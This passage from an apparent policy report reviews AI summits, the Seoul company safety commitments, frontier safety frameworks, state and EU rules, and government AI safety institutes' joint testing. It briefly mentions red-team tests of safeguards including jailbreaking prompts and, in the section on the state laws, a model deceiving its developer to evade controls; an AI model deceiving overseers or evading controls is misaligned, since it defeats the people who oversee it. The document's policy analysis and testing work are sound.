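Governments mostly kept the promises that one or two of them could carry out with their own money and staff. Britain, for example, could open an institute and pay for the report's secretariat without anyone else's approval. Setting the thresholds required many governments to agree on how much risk was too much, and the thresholds are the only item in the table that would have directly affected a decision to release a model.

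It is harder to say how much of this the summits caused. Britain had set up a government team on frontier AI months before Bletchley, and the institute grew out of that team. The summit probably affected the institute's timing and prominence more than the decision to create it. The summits contributed more to the report, which needed many governments to nominate experts and had each summit as a deadline.

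### Why summits move fast and drift

A summit host can act without waiting for a committee, and the fixed date puts pressure on everyone else. A head of government who has invited the world's press wants something to announce, and Velasco and colleagues point out that negotiators can use this publicity to get firm commitments from participants. ISO's leaders cannot hurry a working group in the same way.

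Each host can choose a new subject for its summit. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* describes Bletchley as concerned with existential risk, Seoul with innovation and security, Paris with economic and social effects, and New Delhi with development and inclusion. No permanent staff track unfinished business between summits. After Seoul, nobody was responsible for getting thresholds onto the Paris agenda, and French officials had their own programme to prepare.

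Permanent staff might not have made much difference, however. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as American president three weeks before the Paris summit, and the new administration disliked the emphasis on safety. Just before the summit, Velasco and colleagues accepted that the participating countries' commitment would matter more than any institutional design.

Whether the summits "drifted" also depends partly on one's point of view. Most of the governments that joined in Paris and New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate. Their people may lose jobs to AI or find that it works badly in their language, so those governments had good reason to ask for a broader agenda. As a result, the only regular meeting of leaders about the most capable models spent less time on them.

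### Proposals to reform the series

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by 30 authors from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, proposes ways to keep the speed of the summits and reduce the drift, mainly by splitting each summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group of governments would deal with advanced AI, possibly with AI companies as observers. Governments would be chosen by criteria such as technical capability and having leading developers in their territory. In the second, the host would invite a wider group to discuss uses of AI in the public interest.

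| Proposal | Position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A separate track on advanced AI, with a core group | Not adopted |
| Core members bid to host and vote two years ahead, rotating between regions | The 2028 host was known two years ahead, without such a vote |
| Three successive hosts agree on a shared agenda | Some cooperation between hosts |
| A small team that stays from one summit to the next | Not adopted |
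| A summit every year, with ministers and experts meeting in between | Not adopted |
| Regular contact with the UN and the safety institutes | Some contact with the UN |

The partial successes concern hosting. In June 2025, Switzerland said it intended to host the 2027 summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). It then prepared its offer in close collaboration with India and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). When the Swiss president confirmed the plan in New Delhi, he said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The hosts may well have made these arrangements without reading the proposals, since the G20 has long worked in a similar way.

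The summits have also become less frequent. The gap was almost nine months between Seoul and Paris and 12 months between Paris and New Delhi, and it will be 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva. Velasco and colleagues wanted interim meetings so that governments could respond to new models and check on earlier promises.

A core group would make agreement easier, but it would bring back the problem of who gets a say. The provisional list had 15 countries and the EU, but no African or Latin American country. It also left out Switzerland, which is organising the next summit. Only core members could host, so Switzerland would have been ineligible, even though the same proposal recommended neutral venues.

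### The UN's Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which avoids the problem of invitations because every member state can attend. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Dialogue, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants came from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

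The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, because UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. He was presumably referring to smaller forums such as the summits.

A new scientific panel of 40 experts presented a preliminary report at the Dialogue. The panel has much the same purpose as the International AI Safety Report, and the overlap could waste experts' scarce time. But governments that had no part in commissioning the Safety Report may trust a panel created by the General Assembly more easily.

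At the meeting, Guterres asked for globally harmonised rules, especially to protect children, according to the Miami Herald's *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children*. He announced initiatives including a child safety pledge, a fund for AI in developing countries and a project on AI's environmental effects, but no common tests for frontier models.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes putting the UN at the centre of the whole system. It argues that separate national efforts cannot contain risks that cross borders, and it calls for widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity". Its case for including everyone is good, but a forum of 193 governments seems unlikely to agree on standards quickly.

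### November 2026

Safety returned to the diplomatic agenda in the autumn of 2026, largely outside the summit series. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week that year, compared with three in 2017. It also reports that 32 states and the European Commission backed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models.

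On 9 November, President Macron hosted about 50 participants in Paris and online. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, they backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and Government.nl published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It is separate from the declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign in 2025.

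OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). This promise is more concrete than anything in the New Delhi declaration. If a developer discovered after release that its model was helping someone make a biological weapon, it could switch off a model running on its own servers, but not one whose weights people had already downloaded. A shutdown mechanism also doesn't establish beforehand whether a model is safe to release. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the call "lacks teeth".

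Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the call by 23 November, less than a third of the number of countries that backed the 2025 declaration. A smaller group may have found it easier to agree on something specific. Macron suggested making acceptance of the principles a condition for access to markets, which would give the call force if governments wrote it into law. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

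Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, then hosted a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), countries would agree on safety measures, testing methods and standards, and a minimum level of transparency. Independent bodies would evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and every country would get help applying the framework.

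Guterres called for governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

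A year is a third of the time ISO now allows a project to reach its approval stage. Governments could probably agree on principles for testing by November 2027, but a test that different laboratories can repeat takes longer to develop, so the framework would have to use existing methods or leave the details to someone else. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor will have to persuade the member states, including the United States, which voted against the UN's scientific panel.

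Even a successful negotiation would not bind developers directly. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", but a framework that countries could use to build their own systems. The framework would help governments that are starting from nothing. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, low-income countries have six teams for responding to computer security incidents, while high-income countries have 500.

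Mottley wanted something stronger. She agreed that a developer should have to pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. She would make these requirements a condition of sale. A small country could write such a condition into its contracts without waiting for the UN, though a large supplier might decline to sell there.

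### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and promoting its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Anyone from government, business, research or civil society can take part in events beforehand. The summit will run alongside the ITU's AI for Good meeting, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

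The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to coordinate preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. The Council hopes for partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the summit, but it has not said what governments should agree on about frontier models.

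Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, wrote that the Geneva summit must not end with a group photo, as some summits do. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026), he calls for an international basis for handling extreme risks, as exists for nuclear energy and large banks. He also wants standards and independent testing capacity, because developers still largely test their own models. Members of every parliamentary group backed a motion for more ambition and money, and the government recommends accepting it. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where participants from five regions discussed what would hold governments and companies to their promises.

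### Do declarations change anything?

Sceptics can point out that in 2023 governments warned of catastrophic harm from models that are weak by today's standards. In 2026, with far more capable models in use, more than 80 governments endorsed a text with no comparable warning. No government lost anything by ignoring what it had endorsed. Endorsing a general text also commits a government to little, which may explain why so many did.

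The opposite view is that no one will fund institutes or pass laws until leaders care about the problem, and that a standards committee cannot make them care. Velasco and colleagues credit the first two summits with making AI a higher priority in some countries and strengthening companies' safety teams. Like Pistillo, they also see the summit promises reflected in the EU's code of practice. These effects are plausible, but the evidence comes partly from people with an interest in the summits being seen as successful. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the paper, and Bengio, a co-author, chairs the report that the paper lists among the summits' achievements.

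The events of late 2026 suggest that political will often comes from outside the summits. Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI developers themselves were sounding the alarm, and he cited recent outages and cyberattacks. The New Delhi declaration can hardly explain why leaders became so much more worried a few months later. Summits seem better at turning existing concern into something concrete, such as an institute with a budget, than at creating concern.

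None of the four summit declarations asked a standards body to write a particular test for dangerous capabilities by a particular date. Governments could make such a request in Geneva, where ISO, IEC and the ITU all have their headquarters. They might, for example, ask for a common format for reporting biological risk tests and have the United Arab Emirates report in 2028 on whether it exists, which would make a missed deadline easy to see.

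## The safety promises companies made at the Seoul summit

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, as governments met for the Seoul summit. They promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the Paris summit the following February, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance.

Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not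 signed.

METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposed safety policies of this kind in 2023, only about a year before the summit, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. The UK government then advised companies to set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if they lacked the right safeguards. By the time of the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that the commitments drew on these policies. The summit added promises from other companies to produce something similar by a fixed date.

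### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which contains eight numbered commitments. Companies must assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, at earlier stages, including training. They must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose these thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. They must also monitor how close each model is to a threshold.

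A company may continue to develop or release a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy the model at all. It must also report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments. The text mentions international standards once, without naming any, as something companies will contribute to and take into account.

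Before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a signatory would have to assess the risk, compare it with its threshold, add safeguards, and hold the model back if the safeguards were not enough. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor any of the governments' summit declarations contains a promise to hold a model back.

The company still makes almost every decision. It chooses the threshold and the tests, and it judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. It should consult its home government on the threshold only "as appropriate". It must explain how outsiders take part in its assessments, "if at all", so it could comply by answering that they do not. It can withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk, if the harm from publishing it would be disproportionate to the benefit. It can also change its approach if it publicly explains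 why.

The main advantage of the Seoul commitments over ISO/IEC 42001 is that a company has to publish its thresholds, so outsiders can at least criticise a lax one. But experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The commitments also gave nobody the job of checking compliance, and there was already some reason to worry that companies would not comply. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain test their models before release had not yet done so.

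### Who published a framework

METR counted twelve published frameworks when it updated its report in March 2025, just after the Paris summit. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two from the companies that joined in February. xAI's framework was a draft, which the company replaced with a final version in August.

| Country | Published a framework | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
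| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Z.ai |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and that Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices, but it counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

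The number had not changed by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) criticised all three Chinese signatories for failing to publish frameworks, but said the problem was not specific to China. In July 2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

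Publishing a document was also only part of the promise. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what each framework contains. Of the twelve frameworks, nine had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting a release, but only eight had both. Six of those eight also had conditions for halting development, so fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published a framework with all three elements.

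The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, had reached a similar conclusion shortly after the deadline. In a press release published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group said that most of the original sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise. These included Meta, although it had published a framework.

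### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI. It scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher made the first assessment in each area, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

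The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Companies did relatively well at describing who decides whether a release can go ahead, but none scored above 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how an outsider could tell whether a risk met the description.

A company that copied the best commitment from any of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 51%, nearly three times the median. This makes it harder to argue that stronger frameworks are impractical, though demanding promises may be easier to make when a company's models are too weak to test them.

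The Future of Life Institute assessed more than the frameworks. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

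| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The two assessments are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, then ranked it third with 24%. Both assessments depend mostly on what companies choose to disclose. Stelling and colleagues point out that they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high.

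The most direct way to learn whether a model helps novices make biological weapons is an uplift trial, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models the institute assessed. A company may therefore have a sensible threshold for how much help a model can give novices, but lack the best evidence of whether its model has crossed it.

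### Which companies weakened their promises

Several companies have since loosened their frameworks. The changes below come from Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Change |
| --- | --- |
| xAI | Removed specific capability thresholds between its February 2025 draft and the August version, and made outside testing of safeguards optional |
| Google DeepMind | Made several thresholds less precise in 2025, allowed comparisons with competitors' risks to justify a release, and later dropped its pause commitments in effect |
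| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour |
| Anthropic | Removed its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026 |
| Meta | Weakened its commitment to pause |

xAI's change is the most troubling because of its timing. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in its draft. The final framework, published a month later, no longer contained them. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The later one refers only to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, which is much harder to check.

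The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain why. Anthropic published a long explanation, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic therefore seems to have followed the procedure better, even though it gave up a more important promise. A critic could still argue that this permission should not extend to the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

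The companies have a serious argument for considering competitors when they set risk thresholds. If a careful developer pauses alone, customers may move to a less careful one, and the world may be no safer. But a threshold that depends on competitors can loosen over time. If one company releases a model that helps novices with biological weapons, a second can say that its own, equally dangerous model adds little risk. The first can then use the same argument for a slightly more dangerous successor, and the total risk keeps growing even though each release seems to add little.

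Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

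Governments have meanwhile begun to intervene directly. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. It also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Neither intervention depended on the companies' own thresholds.

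### From promises to binding rules

Three sets of rules now require large developers to have something like the frameworks promised in Seoul. The EU's Code of Practice is technically voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | The Act's duties have applied since August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
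| Framework | Give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk levels | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | The AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
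| Role of standards | Covers the period until European standards exist | Developers explain how they use national and international standards | Much the same as in California |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the EU code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act but has to demonstrate its compliance another way. Mistral has not kept its promise to publish a framework. If it develops a model that the Act treats as a systemic risk, it will have to give the AI Office a framework, though the public may never see it.

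California's law applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It requires them to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk but does not set any. If a developer changes its framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. Companies promised much the same transparency at Seoul, but they faced no penalty for breaking that promise.

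A developer in California that released a model above its own biological threshold could therefore be breaking the law, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear. A developer with a looser threshold could legally release an equally dangerous model. New York's law has the same weakness. The EU's rules are stricter because the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, whatever their frameworks contain. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

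Incident reporting mostly helps after something has gone wrong. Under both state laws, a biological attack that a model made possible would count as a critical safety incident, but a worrying test result before release generally would not. An exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

The laws have also encouraged companies to separate their legal obligations from their voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. If regulators enforce only the compliance document, a company can weaken the more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy with little legal risk.

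### How much came from Seoul?

The best-documented influence of the promises is on California law. In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators noted that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as good practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The law therefore built on what companies were already doing. It is less certain how much of this practice was due to Seoul, since three of the most important developers had policies before the summit. The other nine frameworks came afterwards, most of them in the weeks around the Paris summit, so the deadline very probably brought some of them forward.

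The evidence that the summit commitments shaped the EU code is mixed. Velasco and colleagues, who knew the process well, claimed that the code built on them. Pistillo found overlap between the Seoul text and a draft of the code, but this is weaker evidence because the drafters of both could have taken the idea of capability thresholds from Anthropic's 2023 policy.

New York's governor said that the RAISE Act built on California's law, so any influence from Seoul was probably indirect. Pistillo also describes commitments by 17 Chinese developers to define "safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout development. These resemble the Seoul commitments, but the resemblance doesn't establish that Seoul influenced them.

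### Compared with the standards bodies

Companies had less than nine months after the summit to meet the deadline, and more than half of the eventual signatories published something in roughly that time. By comparison, SC 42 took about 40 months to produce ISO/IEC 42001, which does not deal specifically with biological weapons or other dangerous capabilities. The summit also listed the companies by name, so anyone could see that Mistral had missed the deadline, whereas a company that ignores an ISO standard has usually not broken a promise.

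The process was quick partly because the companies did not have to agree with one another. Each wrote its own framework, and the definitions differ. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. In the version of Meta's framework that METR reviewed, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that helps novices considerably, but no more than a competitor's existing model does, would cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Meta's.

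A standards body could help by writing common definitions, as Pistillo wants ISO or a national body to do. The second draft of the EU code took a similar approach, asking companies to put their risk levels on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The final code requires measurable levels but lets each company define its own.

Outside checks were also weak. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Accreditation bodies supervise many of the auditors who issue ISO certificates, but nobody supervised the Seoul signatories' reviewers, and a company could choose not to have a reviewer. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined included a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without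 interference, so an evaluator who found that a model had crossed a threshold might not be free to tell anyone.

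## The network of government AI safety institutes

Most developers test their own models, so a government that wants to check the results needs its own testing staff. Britain and the United States opened AI safety institutes for this purpose after the Bletchley summit, and several other governments followed. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to link their institutes in a network. The network has no power over developers, but some of its members employ people whose job is to test frontier models, and few people on standards committees do that work.

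### Members and remit

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is a member although it was not part of the Seoul agreement. Germany and Italy were part of that agreement but belong to the network only through the EU.

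In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the announcement to 8 December. The members now focus on how to test advanced AI rather than on how much risk is acceptable. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST.

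China is the most important country outside the network, because its government has more authority than any other over developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In February 2025, several Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, and it could represent China in the network. India, which hosted the 2026 summit, is not a member either, nor is any Latin American country.

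### Three joint tests

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first eight months.

| Date | Institutes | Models | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with eight other members | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
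| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain, with seven other members | A mix of open and closed models | Data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents |

The first joint test was a pilot in which the three institutes tried out ways of testing the same model together. For example, testers can look for invented facts by giving a model a text and checking whether the text supports the model's answers.

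For their second joint test, the institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The institutes reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the AI judge was not always as reliable as the humans.

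Some of this variation probably came from the test rather than the models. A prompt about cheating the American tax office may make little sense when translated literally into Telugu, and a confused answer could look like a refusal. The institutes recommended adapting prompts to local culture, checking the AI judge's instructions more thoroughly and giving human reviewers clearer guidelines.

The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, so they did not rank the models. This was sensible, because an agent's score depends on the tester's choices, such as which tools the agent has and how many times it can try. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at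 least once in ten attempts.

None of the three exercises covered biological weapons. Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested the model's biological capabilities. They did this outside the network's exercises, and two close allies can share a sensitive biological test more easily than ten governments can.

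### Why the method has to come first

A model's test score can depend heavily on how the test is run. In June 2023 the AI company Hugging Face compared three common ways of running MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on Meta's LLaMA 65B model. Two gave about 64% and the third gave 49%. The first two compared how likely the model was to choose each letter, A to D. The third compared how likely it was to write out each answer in full, which often changed the answer it favoured.

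Suppose two countries ban the release of any model that scores above 55% on the same test of dangerous knowledge. If one country scores letters and the other scores full answers, a model like this one would be illegal in the first and legal in the second. A developer that could choose where to be tested would choose the second. Governments therefore need to agree on the test settings before they can apply a shared limit consistently.

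Institutes that share a testing method must still decide what its scores mean. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer exam questions about viruses correctly but be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Righetti suggests first asking what result would convince policymakers that a model was too dangerous, then designing a test that could produce that result, such as a randomised trial with novices. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

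### Fort's case for the institutes

Two months before the network first met, Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) made the fullest case for letting the institutes write standards. It compared three groups of countries that could do the work.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
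| Countries in the Seoul agreement | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul countries | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

Fort expected a small group of like-minded governments to agree on texts and revise them faster than ISO and IEC do. The institutes also employ people who test models, which most of SC 42's members do not. Because the institutes don't depend on income from selling standards, they could offer theirs for free. But a group of mainly rich countries would be writing rules for everyone, and Fort thought China in particular might reject them.

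She did not want to replace SC 42. The institutes could later submit their texts to it, or they could advise their national standards bodies and try to have their own staff appointed as experts. She also warned that most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff before they could write standards.

The record since then supports part of her argument. Three exercises in eight months is quick compared with the pace of ISO and IEC. But the exercises were experiments, and turning them into agreed practice has been slower. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated tests, and NIST (2026) described the result as a "preliminary consensus". They met again in Seoul in 2026. After two years they have not announced any safety thresholds, although setting them was Fort's example of what such a group should be good at.

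Governments never really tried her idea, so it would be unfair to say it failed. They gave the network a narrower remit when she had asked for a wider one. The more likely lesson is that having a few like-minded members helps with technical questions but much less with deciding how much risk to accept. The Trump and Biden administrations differed more on that question than some of the network's members do.

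The network's main weakness is still its limited legitimacy. Its members are nine countries and the EU, and Kenya is the only one from Africa. By comparison, SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, has about 39 participating members. Industry and civil society groups attended the network's 2026 meeting, but only governments belong to it.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* reaches a conclusion close to Fort's but bases it on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. They praised the established bodies' reputation and procedures but saw problems with speed, participation and questions of value. The paper therefore recommends that those bodies leave the newest issues to others. This carries some weight because people who work on standards had more reason than most to defend a larger role for them.

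### How a test could become a standard

The network has no procedure for issuing formal standards, but NIST has been testing a way to give standards bodies drafts to start from. In 2025 it began writing these "zero drafts". NIST chooses a subject, publishes an outline, collects public comments, and writes a full draft. It then offers the draft to a standards body, which can change it freely or turn it down.

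One of six task groups in NIST's consortium of outside organisations is working on one of these drafts, which covers the testing and evaluation of AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The draft could include lessons from the joint exercises, such as a requirement to report the number of attempts and the exact prompts. ANSI could then propose it to SC 42, which already has a joint group on testing AI systems. If SC 42 accepted the project in early 2027, the project would have until early 2030 to reach the approval stage. A technical specification or a text from ETSI could come sooner.

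Like Britain's security code, a zero draft saves a committee time but lets one government make the first choices. People who cannot afford to attend meetings can at least comment on the text while it is still easy to change. NIST's consortium is now tasked with promoting American AI technology as well as developing tests, and NIST says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. These aims are unsurprising for an American agency, but they give other countries reason to read its drafts closely.

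A draft that the whole network had agreed on would start with broader support, but not enough to pass. If only SC 42's 39 participating members voted, a draft standard would need 30 votes in favour, and the network's countries could cast at most nine. The other members, including China, would have to decide whether to accept a method they had not helped to choose.

Some of the most relevant tests may never become part of a public standard, because a classified method can't be included in one. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the American government also has a classified process for testing models.

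### OpenAI's proposal on incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed giving the institutes a much larger role in setting standards. Its executive Chris Lehane had suggested a version of the idea in May, which was to connect CAISI with other countries' institutes to form something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quotes him as saying that China could potentially take part.

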